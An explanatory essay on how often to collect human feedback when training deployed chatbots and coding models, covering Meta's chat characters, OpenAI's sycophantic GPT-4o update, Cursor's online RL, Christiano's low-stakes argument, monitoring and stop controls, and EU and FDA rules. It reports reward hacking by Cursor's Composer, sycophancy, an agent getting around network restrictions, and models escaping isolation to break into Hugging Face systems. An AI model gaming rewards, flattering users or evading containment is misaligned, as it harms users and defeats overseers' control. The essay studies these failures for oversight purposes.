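### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta's work on chat characters, which combined hired labelers with user feedback. The team produced 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model between March 2024 and March 2025, at intervals of 12 days to six weeks. It tested the first seven before the public launch on July 29, 2024, and released the other eight to users of Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web.

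Each release supplied conversations for the next version. The team filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Labelers then either compared alternative responses to these fixed conversations or chatted with a character themselves and compared two responses at every turn. The team trained the main reward model on these preferences and used it to select training examples and, after supervised training and DPO, to score responses in reinforcement learning.

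User behavior had a smaller role. The team built models to predict five signals but used only two of them, the chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up. These helped rank candidate responses for the training data. The team decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the signal favored long answers over useful questions.
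- Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognizing the topic.
- Predictions depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest response.

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of every public version, sending about 10% of traffic to the new model and keeping another 10% on the current one. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of measurement periods in which a user was active. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Both results are relative changes, so if users had been active on 20% of days, a breadth gain of 8.8% would raise that to about 21.8%.

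The last two columns show how often two reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's. One reward model was trained on user conversations and the other on internal ones.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | User reward model | Internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 19, 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 11 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
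| 10 | Sep 30 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 25 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 25 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 5, 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 25 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's detailed results show that six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, one fewer than Meta reports. Seven versions raised breadth and seven raised depth. The discrepancy comes from version 8, which had a small drop in breadth that could be chance. Four versions had gains on both measures that were larger than the margin of error.

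Version 12 was the failed release described earlier, which Meta attributed to overoptimization against the user reward model. The full results make Meta's later rule of keeping win rates below 65% less convincing. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded that limit and did very well, although Meta writes that the versions after the failure stayed within it. The two reward models clearly disagreed about version 12 but not about the other two, so disagreement is a more promising warning sign than a high win rate.

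These tests compare successive products, not labeling schedules, and the products also changed in other ways. Version 9 introduced images on request, which Meta credits with all of that version's 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 began adding images without being asked, which Meta calls the main driver of that version's improvement. In a separate test, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm from online DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. Engagement is also a poor measure of a model's other abilities. Version 7 scored 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

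One experiment isolated freshness better. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Users of the first copy showed 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both copies wrote new responses during training, so the difference came from the conversations that preceded those responses. The freshness of those conversations is a third kind, after that of the samples and the labels. The newer conversations may also have helped by covering newer characters and features.

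### Why reward models failed on the next batch

This project's reward models were only about 55–62% accurate on fixed conversations from later batches. On live chats, accuracy fell from 61–67% on the newest batch in their training data to 50–55% on later batches. On average, reward models lost about two thirds of their advantage over random guessing on fixed conversations and nearly nine tenths on live chats.

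Changes in the model could explain why live chats were harder to predict. In a live chat, the model writes every turn on the character's side, so a new version changes the whole conversation as well as the final pair of responses. But live chats were harder to predict even within the same batch. Version 10, with its unprompted images, came out between the September and October batches, but in the same weeks Meta also changed some of the questions it asked labelers, and the users, characters and topics may have changed too.

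A change in the labelers' standards is less likely to be the main cause, because adding new labels did not make reward models less accurate on old batches. Meta credits this to changing its labeling guidelines as little as possible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a reward model might detect which period a conversation came from and learn a separate standard for each period.

Disagreement among labelers makes all these figures harder to interpret. In another experiment, three people judged each pair, and the team trained and tested reward models on different parts of the same collection. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised accuracy on such labels only from 59% to 60%. On pairs where all three people agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. A reward model can therefore have learned something useful even if it scores below 60% on single labels. But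 disagreement alone can't explain the drop between batches unless the later labels were also much noisier.

Anchor items would show whether the labelers had changed. To test the effect of new models, Meta could have those models respond to September's conversations and ask labelers to compare the responses. Poor accuracy would then suggest that the models were the cause, since the conversations would be the same.

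### How a deployed model shapes its next feedback

Conversations with a deployed model carry its habits into the training data for its successor. Language models tend to imitate the style of the text before them, and much of that text was written by the previous version. When Meta trained a model on such conversations, it removed all emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so the reward model could not favor them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied and amplified the habit from earlier turns. Recent conversations can help a model improve while passing on its predecessor's quirks, and Meta began cleaning its training prompts as well as its reward models.

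The model also affects who remains to give feedback. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of whom like flattery and half dislike it. After a few months, 450 of the first group and 300 of the second are still using it. The share of users who like flattery has risen from 50% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the developers train on the remaining users' ratings, the next version will flatter more and may drive away more of the people who dislike it. An A/B test would not reveal the problem, because it would not include the people who left.

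Hired labelers don't drop out of the data when they dislike a response, so a fixed panel can detect changes that such dropout would hide, provided its members resemble the people the product is meant to serve.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that user ratings can mislead developers even at an ordinary release pace. The company had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. The April version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

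OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

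User ratings probably amplified the problem, since they can favor agreeable responses, but OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not list sycophancy as a concern, and no evaluation measured it before launch. OpenAI released the update because users responded positively. Its A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. They shared a weakness with the new reward because a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on both.

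OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. User feedback had also contributed to the problem. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

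### Retraining several times a day

The company behind Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), has described much faster cycles. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trained the model on users' decisions to accept or reject these suggestions, using a service that handles over 400 million requests a day.

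In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it has an average reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To learn this, it follows the policy gradient, the direction that most increases the average reward $J$:

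$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The average is over actions from the current model, so data collected before an update no longer fit exactly after it. Cursor solved this by releasing the updated model and collecting new decisions, which took one and a half to two hours per cycle.

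The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the measured gain came from withholding unwanted suggestions. Cursor did not compare this schedule with a slower one, and the experiments on lagging responses suggest that a somewhat longer cycle might have worked nearly as well.

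Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, used real-time reinforcement learning to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of tokens from user interactions, convert users' responses into rewards, update the model and test it for regressions before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The team did not publish margins of error.

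Composer also found ways to exploit its reward. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A valid attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid command earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

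In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received zero reward rather than a penalty for code it had not written. The same kind of zero reward had taught Tab to withhold bad suggestions. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking them, and Composer's editing rate began to fall sharply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

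Jackson and colleagues argue that training on continuous user feedback makes exploits more likely but harder to sustain, because real users notice when a model does not do its job. They say each exploit therefore helps engineers find a flaw in the system. Their two examples only partly support this. Users' frustration did not automatically correct either behavior, and engineers had to change how the system calculated rewards. Frequent releases gave the team early evidence of a problem but also exposed users to each new exploit within hours.

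*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system that gets more information from each user by learning from corrections. The system records the code on either side of a model's suggestion, waits until the programmer moves on, and then treats whatever is between those two pieces of code as the right answer. Another language model trims that answer to the part the programmer needed at the time. Training on these examples raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%.

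The results kept improving as the team added data, so the gain may come more from the number of corrections than from how recent they were. The method also depends on programmers to fix mistakes, because any flaw they leave in a suggestion becomes part of the next version's training data.

### Immediate approval and later costs

The case for learning from users is that developers already receive their feedback and that it concerns actual use of the product. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that ignoring this feedback until a person decides to update the system gives up performance indefinitely. Real use also reveals failures that developers might not think to test for. Meta found that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, and that its reward model scored the English replies higher. After the team collected examples and new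 comparisons, the error rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

The main objection is that people may approve of responses that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

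Users do not always prefer a more flattering model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and some received a version instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. If anything, participants liked that version less. One possible explanation is that people enjoy some agreement but find too much off-putting, and that the standard models were already near the level users prefer. If so, training on user ratings would push a model toward that level but not past it, and that level may not be the one that helps users most.

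Ratings from real conversations raise a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations favorably, so a preference model trained on the ratings could learn to encourage such conversations. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the data can't show how the same users would have rated a different response.

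Replacing users with hired labelers may not remove this bias toward sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, including ratings from Chatbot Arena's users and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and its size varied with the topic and the labeling procedure. Developers can, however, instruct labelers to check a claim before rewarding agreement with it.

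A fast training cycle also limits which signals developers can use. A seven-day A/B test lasts as long as 33 of Composer's five-hour cycles. Han and colleagues chose the heart emoji as a signal partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, but this was only a correlation. They found long-term outcomes such as retention much harder to predict from individual responses. A team that retrains every few hours will rely mostly on reactions that arrive within hours, even if it cares about outcomes over months.

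This limitation matters less for code than for personal advice. A programmer often discovers a bad edit soon after accepting it, and Composer's users typically give feedback within an hour. Someone who receives flattering advice about a job or a relationship may not learn for months that it was bad, and may never connect the result with the chatbot. Even for code, the fastest feedback cycle may not remain the best. Cursor expects agents to work for hours before a user returns, which would make feedback less frequent but more informative, because the user would be judging a finished result.

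## What does the labeling schedule mean for oversight?

In each labeling round, people see what the model now writes, so the labeling schedule also affects how soon anyone can notice that training has gone wrong. Ziegler and colleagues learned this when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code, and training began to favor the responses that labelers would like least.

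### A run that nobody was watching

A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, because the KL penalty turns into a bonus for moving away from natural text. This bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty kept working as intended. In effect, the policy learned to maximize

$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The best policy under this formula is proportional to $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which favors fluent text with the lowest possible scores. The task was to continue passages cheerfully, and the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers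 stop a production line.

More labels would not have corrected this fault, because training would have used even a perfectly accurate reward model's scores backwards. The labels would not have looked unusual either. A labeler who sees four explicit continuations still has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that all four were terrible. Labelers therefore need a separate way to report a problem, and either they or someone on duty must have the authority to stop the run.

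Comparing the current model with an older version can provide an automatic alarm. Ziegler's continuous runs already included comparisons between the current policy and the pretrained model. If the two were equally good, the pretrained model would win ten comparisons in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. A rule that paused training after such a streak could have caught the bug overnight if labelers were working. This rule wouldn't work during an offline run, because nobody reads the new policy's responses until training ends.

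### How quickly would labelers notice a fault?

Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of responses and labelers read 7,000 randomly chosen responses a week. If they read the whole sample at the end of the week, they have a 99.9% chance ($1 - 0.999^{7000}$) of seeing the fault at least once. If the fault begins at a random time, the next reading comes 3.5 days later on average.

If labelers instead read 1,000 responses at the end of each day, each day's sample has a 63% chance of containing the fault. They need 1.58 readings on average to see it, and the first comes half a day after the fault begins, so the average delay is about 1.1 days. In general, with a fault frequency of $p$ and $n$ responses read every $T$ days, the average delay is

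$$T\left(\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^n} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to other faults, always with 7,000 responses read per week.

| Share of responses with the fault | Weekly reading | Daily reading | Hourly reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 days | 0.5 days | 0.1 days |
| 0.1% | 3.5 days | 1.1 days | 1.0 days |
| 0.01% | 10.4 days | 10.0 days | 10.0 days |
| 0.001% | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |

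More frequent labeling helps a great deal with common faults but hardly at all with rare ones. If one response in 100,000 is faulty, labelers have to read about 100,000 responses to find one, which takes 100 days at 1,000 a day, whatever the schedule. They can shorten the wait only by reading more responses or choosing them better.

The calculation assumes that the fault is visible, that its frequency stays constant, and that labelers recognize it when they see it. If they recognize only one example in ten, a fault with a frequency of 0.1% takes about 10 days to find, as long as a 0.01% fault that they always recognize. Labelers will never find an invisible fault, such as a false claim that nobody checks.

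A recurring fault is harder to recognize when many people share the labeling. If 100 labelers each read 70 responses in a week, a fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 responses will appear about seven times, but there is only a 21% chance that at least one labeler will see it more than once. Most of those who see it could reasonably dismiss it as a single bad response. Someone has to collect their reports and notice that they describe the same problem.

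A fault can also become more common during training. In the earlier worked example, flattery grew from 0.1% of answers to 43%. Labelers would find a fault like this sooner than the table suggests, but each day of delay would do more damage.

How much a delay matters depends on what the model is doing in the meantime. If it answers a million prompts a day, a fault that appears in 0.1% of responses affects about 3,500 of them before people who read responses weekly see it, and about 1,100 before people who read them daily do. If the company hasn't released the model, the same delay mostly wastes training time, unless the model can do harm during training.

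### When fast correction is enough

Paul Christiano, who worked on both the Atari experiments and Ziegler's study, described conditions under which noticing and correcting faults afterward would be enough. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care instead about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

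Under this condition, developers don't have to foresee every situation the model will meet. When its circumstances change, it may behave badly for a while, but developers can train it on the decisions it is now making until it adapts. Each bad decision does little harm, so the period of adaptation does little harm too.

Christiano's more formal argument splits the total loss into the losses caused by single decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the total value people can expect if the system makes decision $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as intended forever after. Let $y_t$ be its actual decision and $y_t^*$ the decision of a well-behaved system with the same abilities. The total shortfall over $T$ decisions is

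$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

The sum works because the value still available after each decision is the starting point for the next. If developers could calculate $U_t$, they could use it as the reward and train the system on each decision in turn. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, those with convex losses, theory guarantees that the shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Christiano sets the goal of keeping it within a constant multiple of

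$$h\,k\sqrt{T}$$

Here $h$ is the largest loss one decision can cause (he writes it as $\rho$), and $k$ is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training on a given decision can take effect. The average shortfall per decision is proportional to $hk/\sqrt{T}$, so it halves when $T$ quadruples.

The labeling schedule affects this limit through the latency, $k$. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, moving from weekly to daily correction reduces $k$ from 7,000 to 1,000 and makes the limit seven times as tight. But $k$ covers sampling responses, labeling them, retraining the model and releasing it. If a team labels daily but releases quarterly, the latency for users is at least three months.

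The limit is loose. The total loss over $T$ decisions can never exceed $hT$, so, ignoring constants, the limit adds no information until $T$ exceeds $k^2$. In this example, that would take nearly three years with daily correction and more than a century with weekly correction. The formula gives researchers a target but doesn't forecast losses in a real project. The guarantee also requires convex losses, which neural networks lack. Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them, but he gives only an informal argument.

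The argument fails if a single decision can do lasting damage. Christiano's condition is that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a day, labelers read 1,000 of them, and one decision in a million would cause a disaster. The first disaster would come after about 10 days on average, and labelers would have only a 1% chance of reading the decision that caused it. Even if they did, they would read it after the model had acted. Preventing such a disaster requires limiting what the model can do or checking its decisions before it acts.

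Retraining also can't correct errors that the people giving feedback cannot see. Christiano points out that even if every big change took thousands of small steps, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people couldn't understand any of them. His argument assumes a good measure of what each decision is worth, but the labeler's understanding limits how well a preference label can measure this. Some consequences also appear only years after the model has trained on the label.

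A later commenter on the post argues that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, and that the remaining danger is a deceptive system that acts abruptly and irreversibly. Some of the evidence on feedback makes the first claim look too optimistic. People rewarded low-stakes faults such as copied sentences in Ziegler's summaries and needless goodbyes from Meta's assistant.

### What slower rounds make possible

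The speed of continuous labeling helps with low-stakes faults but makes other kinds of oversight harder. For example, it left Ziegler's team little time to check labels before using them.

A pause gives developers time to run such checks and find independent judges. Ziegler and colleagues warned that using the same labelers to train and evaluate a model is "perilous". A good result shows that the policy has learned to satisfy those labelers, but not that their judgments capture what the developers want. Outside judges or expert fact-checkers may take days to give a better answer.

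Evaluators also need a version of the model that stays the same while they test it. If a company updates its model every five hours, it will have made about nine updates by the end of a two-day evaluation, and the results will describe an old version. They may still be useful if each update is small, but someone has to show that they apply to the current version.

Labelers who read responses daily find new faults sooner, but frequent updates make it harder to find out which change caused a problem, because labelers see fewer responses from each version. Suppose that labelers read 7,000 responses a week and that an update raises a fault's frequency from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the version stays fixed for a week, they should see about 21 faults instead of 7, a difference that chance would almost never produce. If the model changes daily, they read only 1,000 responses from that version and should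 see about 3 faults instead of 1. An alarm set at three faults would miss the increase 42% of the time, and it would go off on 8% of days with no increase.

Slower rounds also let a specific person take responsibility for each version. That person can read the test results, ask for more tests and refuse to release the model. With an update every two hours, someone would have to make 12 such decisions a day, and in practice people would leave most of them to an automatic test. A pause gives people time to make a good decision, though they can still make a bad one, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

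A team can read a model's responses more often than it updates the model, for example by reading every day and releasing a new version once a month. This gives the team early warning of problems and a stable version to test, but users' problems take longer to fix unless the team can also withdraw a bad version quickly.

### Staged review and the power to stop

OpenAI now uses different safeguards before and after release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

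During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access. It keeps controls strict at this stage partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Labelers couldn't review them all either, since even 7,000 responses a week would be a tiny sample of what a large run produces.

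OpenAI tests a model's behavior before employees start using it for ordinary work, when it can gain access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. These tests include replaying records of past coding work. Before external release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and outside organizations test the most capable models. 日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI reviews past alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behavior has changed.

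Some of OpenAI's reviews happen during training as well as between stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones.

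OpenAI uses automatic monitors to examine far more activity than people could read. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

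These monitors and human labelers can find different faults. Monitors could catch a rare security violation that labelers would probably never see. They are less likely to detect that answers have become flattering or evasive, unless developers built them to check for this. Labelers can notice a change that nobody anticipated, but they need a way to report it.

Detecting a problem is useful only if someone can stop the run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the systems that generate responses, so researchers don't each have to program a stop button, and it also stops output if Control Room itself fails. Such a control could have ended Ziegler's run only if someone had been awake to use it.

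An incident on September 20, 2026, shows that most of the delay in stopping a training run can come from deciding whether to stop it. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours after the review began. Cutting the halting time from 35 seconds to zero would have made almost no difference.

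OpenAI's August policy addresses this problem by making a pause the default. When monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have stopped the run in the September incident about two hours earlier. A labeler's stop button could work the same way, pausing training until a researcher has read the reported responses.

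Some damage happens too quickly for even these controls. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another round of preference labels could make a repeat less likely, but it couldn't undo the intrusion. Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes acts of this kind.

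### Legal approval for models that keep learning

When a model changes too often for anyone to approve each version, a regulator can require approval of the process for changing it. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education and credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete a new assessment after any substantial modification.

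The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. According to *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, a change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

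A provider could try to use this exception for regular labeling rounds. Its documentation might specify who labels the data, under which instructions, how far the policy may move and which tests each update must pass. Adding user ratings as a new reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would probably fall outside such a plan. The exception may also not cover rounds in which people choose the data and decide when to retrain, since the recital refers to automatic adaptation.

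Article 15 of the 2024 Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Meta's chat characters, which picked up emoji from their predecessor's conversations, show how such a feedback loop can form, although they are not a high-risk use. Cleaning the labels would not be enough to meet the requirement if the prompts contained the same bias.

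These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the eight categories of high-risk use listed in the Act. For other high-risk systems, they apply from August 2028. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, according to the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The labeling rounds that produce the first version of a chatbot are therefore mostly outside these rules, and many general chatbots would not count as high-risk after release either.

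The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves planned changes to medical devices in a similar way. Congress gave it this authority in December 2022, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance for devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan lists the intended changes and assesses their benefits and risks. It also describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

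The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application, while most providers of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act carry out the conformity assessment themselves. FDA review is therefore a stronger outside check, but it covers only medical devices.

Approval in advance suits changes with predictable results, such as retraining a scanner's software on images from a new machine. A preference-labeling round is less predictable because its results depend on what labelers will choose. A plan can fix the instructions and the number of labels, but not what the model will learn from them. To be useful as oversight, the plan would also need to limit the outcome, such as by setting a maximum error rate on a fixed test, and require updates to stop if a version exceeds those limits.

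### What should trigger a new round?

Developers can start a new labeling round after a set amount of time, after the policy has moved a set distance, before a release, or in response to an alert. The best trigger depends on what makes the risk grow.

| Trigger | Risk it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Changes in users, topics, preferences or labelers | Rapid training between two dates |
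| Distance moved | A reward model that no longer covers what the policy writes | Small changes with large effects, and changes outside the model |
| Release or new access | Harm to more users or more important systems | Faults that do damage during training |
| Alert | Rare and serious acts | Faults that nobody has reported or built a monitor to detect |

Labeling at fixed intervals suits risks that grow even when the policy stays the same. Users may bring new topics, or events may make an old answer wrong. A monthly round of labeling could reveal these changes, while a measure of how far the policy has moved would stay at zero. But a fixed schedule works poorly during optimization, when the policy changes quickly.

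Scheduling labeling by how far the policy has moved is better suited to limiting overoptimization, because existing labels go out of date as the policy moves. A team could pause training whenever the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit and have people judge the new responses. The limit should depend on the reward model and the training method, since Gao and colleagues found that both affect how far a policy can safely move.

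Measuring the KL divergence from the pretrained model would not have distinguished Ziegler's faulty run from a successful one. The team held the divergence near a fixed target, so a policy trained on the reversed reward could have stayed at the same distance from the pretrained model while moving in the opposite direction. A team can use this distance to decide when to read the responses, but not to judge whether they are good.

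A model needs a separate check at release because the risk can grow even if the model doesn't change. When OpenAI gives employees a model that can read internal messages and source code, the model may be identical to the one it tested in isolation, but a mistake can now do more damage. The same applies when developers connect a chatbot to a payment system. The number of labels should depend on how many people the new version will reach and what it will be able to do.

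Rare, serious acts by a model call for an immediate stop and an investigation. Labels may later help teach the model to avoid similar acts, but waiting for the next labeling round could let the act happen again.

Developers can combine these triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise its risk, and a formal review at least every 12 months. That framework governs risk assessments, but a labeling schedule could work the same way. Changes in the model or its use would trigger most labeling rounds, and a required round after a maximum interval would catch problems that the other triggers missed.

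Checking a model both daily and before each release requires holding back some labels. With 7,000 labels a week, a team could have people read 500 responses a day and save the other 3,500 for a round before a weekly release. The average delay in finding a fault that appears in 0.1% of responses would rise from 1.1 days to 2.0. But the pre-release round would have a 97% chance of including an example of the fault before the new version was trained further or shown to users.
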